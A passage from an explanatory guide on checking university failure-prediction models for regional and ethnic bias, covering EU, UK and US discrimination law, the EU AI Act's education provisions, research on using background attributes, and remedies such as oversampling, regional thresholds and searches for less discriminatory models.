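Location would seldom pass the UK test. At the invented university, 80 of the 200 outlying students belong to the ethnic majority, so a rule against outlying students would disadvantage some of the majority too. Even a perfect match in the data may not be enough. Weerts and colleagues found that all 23 people from Laos in a US census dataset had the same recorded racial category, but they doubt that a court would accept birth in Laos as an inextricable proxy. The sample is tiny, and there is no clear reason to think they would have been born elsewhere if their race had been different.

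A combination of features could come closer. The researchers imagine a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. Attendance alone doesn't reveal a person's sex, but attendance and an age above a certain limit together do. Similarly, a model might combine a school, a graduation year and an exam language that together pick out a single ethnic group. The tests for proxy capacity and proxy use can find such combinations, though it is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept.

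### US federal law without disparate impact

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to programmes that receive federal money, including most US universities. For decades, federal agencies' regulations under Title VI also covered practices with unintended discriminatory effects. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue over such effects, so students depended on the agencies to enforce the regulations.

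The Justice Department eliminated disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Education did the same in *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 24 July 2026. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, and individuals can still sue over it.

The U.S. Department of Education argues that the change restores Title VI's original meaning, avoids constitutional problems, reduces confusion and lowers universities' compliance costs. The change also follows an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. In its announcement, the department says the old rules let demographic data alone establish a violation, which effectively forced schools to consider race.

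The claim about demographic data overstates what the old rules did. Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) report in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* that the department found no unjustified impact in some of its investigations into school discipline under President Obama, so a disparity alone did not decide every case. The argument about incentives is stronger, because a school that fears an investigation may try to make its figures more equal even when it has a good justification for the difference.

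Sixty civil-rights and education groups condemned the change in a joint statement, the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). They argue that apparently neutral policies, such as those on discipline and school closures, can do unjustified harm even when better alternatives exist. They also object that the department gave the public no chance to comment. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund told Walsh and Sawchuk that the old rules had influenced schools' policies even when the government rarely enforced them.

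The change matters particularly for predictive models because their unequal effects are often unintentional. Under *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), a court can treat a disparity as evidence of intent, but it usually needs other evidence too. Knowing about the disparity isn't enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court required proof that a decision-maker had acted at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A university that measured a racial gap and kept its model because it was accurate would therefore not be liable under Title VI for that reason alone.

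State law may still cover unintentional effects. California bars discrimination in programmes that the state runs or funds, and its regulations extend the ban to practices with a discriminatory effect. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars state and local government from using criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender. Both states allow private lawsuits. A university should check for litigation over the federal change, because a court could set the new rule aside if it agreed that the department should have invited comments.

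### Support aimed at a region

US universities face a different risk if they use region to decide who gets help. In July 2025, the attorney general sent federal agencies the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025). The memo treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an institution chooses them because they correlate with a protected characteristic, or intends them to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. Its examples include recruitment in areas chosen mainly for their racial or ethnic composition and a scholarship for "underserved geographic areas" meant to increase participation by a racial group.

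The same programme could therefore be acceptable or suspect depending on the reason for it. Suppose the invented university offers mobile data to all students in an outlying region because its records show frequent outages there. That reason is unrelated to ethnicity. But if the planning documents said that the university chose the region to improve the pass rate of its ethnic minority, region would count as a proxy under the memo, even though students of every ethnicity there were eligible.

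The Justice Department advises institutions to document legitimate reasons for criteria that might correlate with a protected characteristic and to check whether those criteria are proxies for it. The university could go further and offer mobile data to anyone with a poor connection, including students in the capital.

The memo complicates how an assessor can respond to a racial gap, because it warns that intending to influence demographic representation risks breaking the law, even if the method is neutral. A university that changes its model to reduce wrong predictions would have a reason unrelated to race, but one that changes it to reach a target share of minority students would face much more legal risk. In the EU, by contrast, the university might have to look for an equally effective model that disadvantages the affected group less.

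Courts have been more tolerant of geographic criteria than the memo suggests. In 2023, federal appeals courts upheld two admissions plans for selective public schools, one in Fairfax County, Virginia, that reserved places for pupils from each middle school, and one in Boston that allocated most places by postcode. Both courts found that the challengers had not shown a disparate impact on the pupils they represented, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in either case.

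The memo's "best practices" are expressly non-binding, and the Justice Department could replace or withdraw the memo much more easily than a regulation, so a university should confirm its current status before relying on it. The university should also distinguish the memo from a February 2025 Education Department letter with a similar position on proxies. A federal court in Maryland set that letter aside in August 2025 because the department had not followed the required procedure.

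### Educational systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even if nobody has shown discrimination. Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets into educational institutions, or assigning people to them
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or could access
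- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

A model that helps decide admissions is clearly high-risk, but one that only suggests whom to tutor is harder to classify. A university that uses predictions of failure to choose a student's exercises or course level comes close to the second or third use, although predicting failure isn't quite the same as evaluating what a student has learned. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow preparatory task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, and predicting one student's performance from personal data would normally count as profiling.

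Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for possible bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed them. For educational uses, the new date is 2 December 2027. Discrimination and data-protection law apply in the meantime.

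Checking for ethnic bias often requires data on students' ethnicity, which EU data-protection law puts in a special category that institutions can process only in limited circumstances. A student's region is usually ordinary personal data, so a university can compare regions more easily than ethnic groups. It might then find a regional gap but lack the data to establish whether the gap amounts to ethnic discrimination.

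The AI Act partly addresses this problem. Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. Developers must also restrict access to the data, not share it with others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

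The European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that use a system they did not develop. Before collecting data, a university should check the final wording, especially who may rely on the permission and how strictly it defines necessity. The university may not need to hold each student's ethnicity if it can use totals from a statistics office, as in the Dutch grant audit.

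### One model used for tutoring and then for admission

Suppose the invented university first uses its model to offer tutoring to every flagged student, and later to reject flagged students who apply to its master's programme. The table shows the ethnic gaps, assuming that failure rates and the model's error rates are the same for both ethnic groups within each region.

| Measure | Ethnic minority | Other students |
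|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, among all students | 28.5% | 20.4% |
| Not flagged, among students who fail | 28.5% | 25.7% |
| Flagged, among students who pass | 13.4% | 6.0% |

The comparable students are those who need help. The model misses slightly more of them in the ethnic minority, even though the majority gets fewer tutoring offers (first row). The difference in misses is under 3 points and could easily be due to chance, so a claim of indirect discrimination in the EU or UK would probably fail because it couldn't show a particular disadvantage. If the data did establish one, the university would still have a legitimate aim, and it could reduce the harm by letting unflagged students ask for tutoring.

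Using the model for admission is much harder to defend. If all 1,000 students applied, the model would reject 13.4% of minority students who went on to pass the course, compared with 6.0% of other students who did. The 95% interval for the gap is about 1.5 to 13 percentage points, so the disadvantage is probably real.

On the evidence so far, the university could not justify using the model for master's admissions. Choosing students who can complete the programme is a legitimate aim, but the model predicts failure in one undergraduate course. The university would need evidence that it also predicts who completes a master's degree. It would then have to show that exam results, interviews or a model with a smaller gap could not identify these students as well. Even if the university showed both, a court would have to weigh the benefit against the loss of places by capable applicants.

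In the US, neither use would breach Title VI unless the university intended to discriminate. In California or Illinois, a student at a public university might still be able to challenge the admission rule because of its effect. The tutoring offer probably wouldn't conflict with the July 2025 memo, because the university applies the same threshold to everyone and didn't choose it to favour an ethnic group.

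In France, students from outlying regions could complain about the admission rule without needing data on ethnicity. The university would have to justify the regional gap in false positives directly.

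## Choosing what to change in the model or the support it triggers

A university that finds a harmful regional gap can change the model's inputs, training or threshold. It can also leave the model alone and change the course or the help it offers. The most disputed choice is whether the model should use a student's background at all.

### The case for including background

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) predicted which new students at a large US public university would not return the following autumn. Their data covered 93,457 residential students and 24,198 students on fully online degrees. One version of each model used 58 features from administrative records, such as grades, courses taken and school results, while the other left out four protected attributes: gender, underrepresented-minority status, first-generation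 college status and high financial need. They trained both versions on earlier cohorts and tested them on the students who entered in 2018.

Leaving out the attributes made almost no difference to accuracy. In the better of two types of model, recall fell from 67.3% to 67.1% among online students and stayed at 54.1% among residential students. The gaps in errors between groups didn't change significantly either. One reason is that the four attributes, even together, predicted very little of the variation in dropout.

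Including the attributes did slightly change students' order in the risk ranking. It moved first-generation residential students down by an average of 62 places in a list of 14,275, and other residential students up by 27. Yu and colleagues see this as a reason to include the attributes, because groups with higher dropout rates received slightly lower risk rankings. They also argue that leaving the attributes out can be a form of colour-blindness that ignores structural inequality.

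The lower ranking protects first-generation students if the score triggers penalties. If the score triggers tutoring, the lower ranking puts a group with a higher dropout rate (17.9% against 13.5%) slightly further from help. It could still be right if the other model overestimated their risk, but checking this would require calibration results for each group. Either way, the shift is 62 places, less than half a percent of the list.

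### The case for using background only to check models

Baker and colleagues reply that the evidence for better predictions is mixed, and that including background has drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, it can displace more useful features. If homelessness and poor attendance often occur together, a model may give weight to homelessness that it would otherwise give to attendance, which a school can more easily improve.

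Group membership also stays the same when a student's prospects improve. If a support programme raises a group's graduation rate, a model trained on earlier students will still count membership as a risk. Students from advantaged groups can suffer too, because a model that relies heavily on background may rate a wealthy student as low-risk despite failing grades.

Baker and colleagues answer the objection about colour-blindness by arguing that including race can also hide racism. A teacher who sees race listed as a reason for risk may blame the group's culture instead of the school's practices. Baker and colleagues accept that including background can sometimes be justified, but want researchers to defend the decision each time. Most of the harms they describe are plausible but unmeasured. They suggest testing for these harms by studying what staff decide after seeing predictions that use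 background.

### Later evidence

*Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* reports the most relevant result on location, because its Open University models could use students' region and the deprivation of their home area. Models using only background features predicted no better than assuming that every student would pass. Adding those features to study data did not change the better model's F1 score of 0.91.

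A simpler model still gave background features 13% of its total weight, and deleting them changed a third of its predictions. The researchers conclude, contrary to Yu and colleagues, that including background isn't harmless even when accuracy stays the same. But they didn't retrain the model after deleting the features, so the one-third figure probably overstates how much predictions would differ between models trained with and without background.

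*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) also found that leaving out sensitive attributes had little effect on performance. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of opioid addiction treatment, removing race barely changed one model's AUC, from 0.689 to 0.688, but narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white patients from 27 percentage points to 16. A university therefore has to train its model with and without the sensitive attribute and compare the two versions on its own students.

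### How far the arguments apply to location

Yu and colleagues did not include location among the four attributes they tested, or clicks and log-in times among their features. Such LMS data may reveal more about region than administrative records do. If so, adding region would improve accuracy even less, but leaving it out would also provide less protection. Yu and colleagues suggest that background might matter more where inequalities are larger, which could apply to a country with very uneven internet access.

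The objection about useful features is especially strong for location. A university can lend a student a modem, but knowing that the student is from an outlying region doesn't help it much. If a new cable fixed the region's connections, a model with region as an input would keep predicting worse results for students there until the university retrained it. Regions are also crude categories. The Visayas, for example, has both rich and poor areas. The argument about colour-blindness applies least, unless region closely follows ethnicity.

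The best default is to leave region out of the model's inputs but record it for checks. Including it can be reasonable if the score only triggers offers of help, the label is sound, and recall improves for the region's students in a later cohort. Before including it, the university should try to measure the cause directly. Averaging out region is an intermediate option.

### The remedies compared

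| Change | How it works | Data needed | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove location | The model has no direct input for region | None | Very low | Other features reveal region |
| Remove revealing features | The model has fewer clues to region | Regions for a sample of students | Lower accuracy | The remaining features supply the same clues |
| Measure the cause | Outage or connection data explain unusual activity | Surveys, connection tests or outage records | Collection and privacy | The worst-connected students go unmeasured |
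| Reweight or oversample | Outlying students have more influence on training | Regions for the training data | Possibly more errors elsewhere | The model learns the quirks of a few students |
| Add a fairness constraint | Training limits the gap in a chosen metric | Regions for the training data and, for error rates, reliable outcomes | Lower accuracy | Errors rise in both regions until they match |
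| Set regional thresholds | Each region has its own cutoff for a flag | Every student's current region | Legal risk | One kind of error replaces another |
| Change the course or support | The university removes an obstacle or offers help directly | Knowledge of the obstacle | Money and staff time | The help doesn't work or doesn't reach students |

Measuring the cause can remove many false positives, though it may also remove some correct flags. The invented university's model flagged 20 of the 30 outlying students who missed deadlines because of storms, 15 of whom passed. If the university stopped counting these missed deadlines, all 20 might lose their flags, which would lower the region's false-positive rate from 20% to 9% but also its recall from 70% to 62%. Automatic extensions during outages would have a similar effect on the records and also give students time to catch up.

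A list of the model's most important features won't identify the obstacle. Missed deadlines might top the list even if the underlying problem is an unreliable power supply. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) describes the criticism that such rankings do not show which causes an institution should act on.

### Oversampling

Oversampling repeats the records of a small group in the training data. The invented university would have to include the record of each student from the outlying region four times to give the two regions equal influence. Reweighting has a similar effect without copying records.

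In *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023) tested oversampling on data from 191 students in a linear algebra course at a European university. Their original model missed 58% of failing students with foreign school diplomas and 42% of other failing students. Oversampling by gender narrowed the gap between men and women but widened the gap by country of diploma from 16 points to 26. Oversampling combinations of gender and country reduced both gaps to 2 points.

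The researchers also grouped students by study habits, such as how regularly they worked, and oversampled the smaller groups. This reduced the country gap to 9 points without using demographic data in training. A university that knows only some students' locations could try the same method and check the result on those students.

These improvements are probably overstated. Only about 80 students failed the course, so the results varied widely between test sets. The researchers also reported only the most successful of several oversampling methods for each grouping. Differences in group size aren't the only cause of unequal error rates, either. In the researchers' second dataset, from an educational game, two school districts had similar numbers of pupils, but the model missed 73% of struggling pupils in the wealthier district and 57% in the other. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial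 Learning* (2025) adds that oversampling can make a model rely too heavily on a few repeated examples.

### Regional thresholds and fairness constraints

Suppose the invented university raises the predicted risk needed to flag the outlying region's students from 50% to 75% and keeps it at 50% for the capital's. The outlying region's false-positive rate falls from 20% to 4%, close to the capital's 4.7%. But its recall falls from 70% to 40%, because 18 failing students lose their flags. This trade might be good if flags led to penalties, but it would be very bad if they led to tutoring, because those 18 students would miss out on help.

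McConvey and colleagues found similar problems when they tested six ways of adjusting a model's predictions after training, without changing the model itself. They ran the tests on a stand-in they built for the Ontario college's commercial model, whose inputs included part of each student's postal code.

One method switches selected predictions to bring groups' error rates closer together while keeping overall accuracy above a minimum. The model had missed a larger share of unsuccessful women than of unsuccessful men, and the method narrowed this gap from 15.5 percentage points to 10.3. A dashboard that displayed only the gap would have shown an improvement, even though the share missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men.

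For two other methods, the researchers' software treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. When they compared students by residency, the smallest group was international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often than domestic students. One method raised their predicted success further, and the share of unsuccessful international students it missed rose from 56% to 77%. An outlying region is often the smallest group too, so software with this rule could remove that region's students from advisors' lists.

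A university that buys its model may be unable to retrain it or remove features. It can still change the course, extend deadlines and offer help to students the model hasn't flagged.

### The AP statistics study

*Balancing Act* (Cheng, Pei and Liu, 2025) compared several remedies on data from 215 students who took Advanced Placement (AP) statistics, a course that can earn college credit, at seven Indiana high schools in 2019–20. The researchers counted students as at risk if they scored below 3 out of 5 on the final exam. They trained four types of model at each of three stages. The table gives the average results before any remedy.

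| Data available | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Background only | 57.6% | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| Background and first assignment | 56.9% | 31.9% | 46.4% |
| Background and two assignments | 60.4% | 41.7% | 49.8% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend identifying students after the first assignment, when the average gaps between racial groups were below 20 percentage points on all four of their fairness metrics. But the models missed about two-thirds of at-risk students at that stage. A 20-point limit is also generous, since the invented university's 16-point gap in flag rates would pass.

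Oversampling by race raised accuracy sharply but widened the gap in flag rates at every stage. Separate thresholds for racial groups then narrowed that gap but slightly reduced accuracy in the first two stages. Removing race as well did not significantly change accuracy, and it significantly changed only one of 12 fairness comparisons.

The rise in accuracy may not be real. The paper describes oversampling the data before splitting them into training and test sets. About half of the enlarged dataset would consist of copies of roughly 25 students' records, so a test set drawn from it would include many students whose records were also used to train the models. The significance tests are also weak evidence, because they compare the scores of four algorithms and don't measure how much the results would vary with different students.

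The study had no regional variable, and nobody received support because of a prediction. It is a useful warning that oversampling can widen a gap, but a university can't use it to learn which remedy helps students.

A 2021 study by Hall and colleagues, cited in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025), found that coaching at community colleges helped students stay enrolled, but the size of the effect varied between demographic groups. A university should therefore check whether its support works in each region.

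### Who should get a connection voucher?

Suppose the invented university can give students mobile-data vouchers that cost €60 each per term. Giving one to each of the 200 outlying students would reach only 100 of the university's 180 students with poor connections. With a perfectly accurate connection test, the university could reach all 180 with 180 vouchers.

Suppose testing costs €5 for each of the 1,000 students, and a realistic test finds 85% of poor connections and wrongly reports 5% of good ones as poor. The last row of the table assumes that the university gives a voucher to anyone who asks, and that 150 students with poor connections and 60 with good ones ask for one.

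| Rule | Vouchers | Poorly connected students reached | Total cost | Cost per poorly connected student reached |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All outlying students | 200 | 100 | €12,000 | €120 |
| Perfect test | 180 | 180 | €15,800 | €88 |
| Realistic test | 194 | 153 | €16,640 | €109 |
| On request | 210 | 150 | €12,600 | €84 |

With a fixed budget, the regional rule can reach more students with poor connections than a test can. If the university had only €12,000, testing everyone would leave enough for 116 vouchers. With the realistic test, about 91 of them would go to these students, fewer than the 100 reached by the regional rule. With the perfect test, all 116 would.

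The assessor should also compare the test's errors across regions. Of the 27 students it misses, 20 might be from the outlying region and 7 from the capital, because an online test works badly for students who are often offline. The university should give borderline students a voucher, since an unnecessary voucher wastes €60 but a missed student may fail a course.

Testing also collects information about students' homes. If a tenth of the students with poor connections refused the test for this reason, it would miss 18 of them even if it were perfectly accurate. The university could store only whether a student qualifies, delete that record when the voucher expires, and ask students separately for permission before using it in the grade model.

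Offering vouchers on request requires the least data and, on these assumptions, costs the least per student reached. It also carries less legal risk than regional targeting, but it works only if the offer reaches students who are rarely online.

These figures are not evidence that vouchers improve results. Vouchers won't help with problems such as power cuts or shared laptops. If there are too few vouchers for everyone who qualifies, the university could allocate them by lottery and compare the results of students who receive one with those who don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 30%, it would need about 350 students in each group, which would take roughly four years at 180 students a year.

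### Searching for a less unequal model

Models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so a university may be able to reduce a regional gap with little loss of accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that some effort will almost certainly turn up an equally accurate, less discriminatory model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes an argument that the organisation using a model, rather than the person challenging it, should do the searching.

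The search could work as follows:

1. Set minimum standards before training. For example, overall accuracy and each region's recall may fall by no more than 2 percentage points.
2. Train many models with different features, settings and random starting points.
3. Test them on students outside the training data, and discard any that fall below the standards.
4. Choose the model with the smallest gap in the metric that matters most for the intended use.
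5. Test that model once on a third set of students.

The search for a less discriminatory model doesn't have to be very long. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than 10. The paper also gives a rule for stopping when another model is unlikely to help much.

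The last step is necessary because whichever model looks best will do so partly by luck. With 140 passing students in the outlying region, a false-positive rate of 20% has a standard error of 3.4 points. If 60 models all had this true rate and their errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would be about 12%. Models tested on the same students make many of the same errors, so luck would lower the rate by less than this, but the drop could still be mistaken for progress.

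### When accuracy and equality conflict

Suppose the search at the invented university produces two alternatives to the current model.

| Model | Accuracy | Failing students flagged, capital | Failing students flagged, outlying | Passing students flagged, capital | Passing students flagged, outlying |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current | 88.4% | 120 of 160 | 42 of 60 | 30 of 640 | 28 of 140 |
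| A | 88.5% | 118 of 160 | 43 of 60 | 36 of 640 | 20 of 140 |
| B | 87.3% | 96 of 160 | 36 of 60 | 32 of 640 | 7 of 140 |

Model B has the same recall and false-positive rate in both regions, but it is a bad choice for tutoring because it misses more failing students in both regions than model A does. It misses 88 in total, compared with 59 for model A, and 7 of the additional 29 are from the outlying region. Model A is slightly more accurate than the current model and has a smaller gap in false positives between regions, so the university should use it for tutoring.

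If the university used scores to suspend grants, B would do less harm than A because it would wrongly penalise 39 passing students rather than 56. The university would still have to justify using a score for this purpose at all.

Sometimes no model is better for everyone. For example, the only way to flag five more failing students in the outlying region may be to miss twelve more in the capital. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) discusses choosing among models according to values such as fairness, but no metric can determine how much an institution should value each region's students. The people responsible for student support should first ask whether a lower threshold and more advisors would avoid the conflict. If not, they should decide using counts like these.

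### Records and new checks

Another assessor should be able to repeat the assessment from the university's records. These should include:

- the model's version, features, label, threshold and training dates
- the definition of each location group and the number of students with no recorded location
- each region's results, with uncertainty ranges
- the alternatives tested, the standards set beforehand, and who made the final choice and why
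- the help offered after each flag, whether the student accepted it, and what happened next

Some changes should trigger a new check before the next annual review.

| Event | What may change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The university recruits from a new region | The model has few training examples from there | Errors and calibration for the new students |
| The university changes its LMS or app | The same behaviour produces different features | Whether the features reveal region, and the errors in each region |
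| Connections improve or deteriorate | Activity reflects location more or less strongly | Outage effects, connection quality and who needs vouchers |
| Staff use the score for a new purpose | Different errors do the most harm | The main metric, the threshold and the legal justification |

A change of platform can alter what a feature measures even if its name stays the same. If a new app keeps students logged in for a month, everyone who uses it will log in less often. A model trained on the old data could treat this as disengagement, particularly in regions where most students use phones.

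Annual figures will also vary by chance. A single rise in the outlying region's false-positive rate from 20% to 24% is weak evidence that the model has worsened, but similar rises over several years would justify a new investigation.
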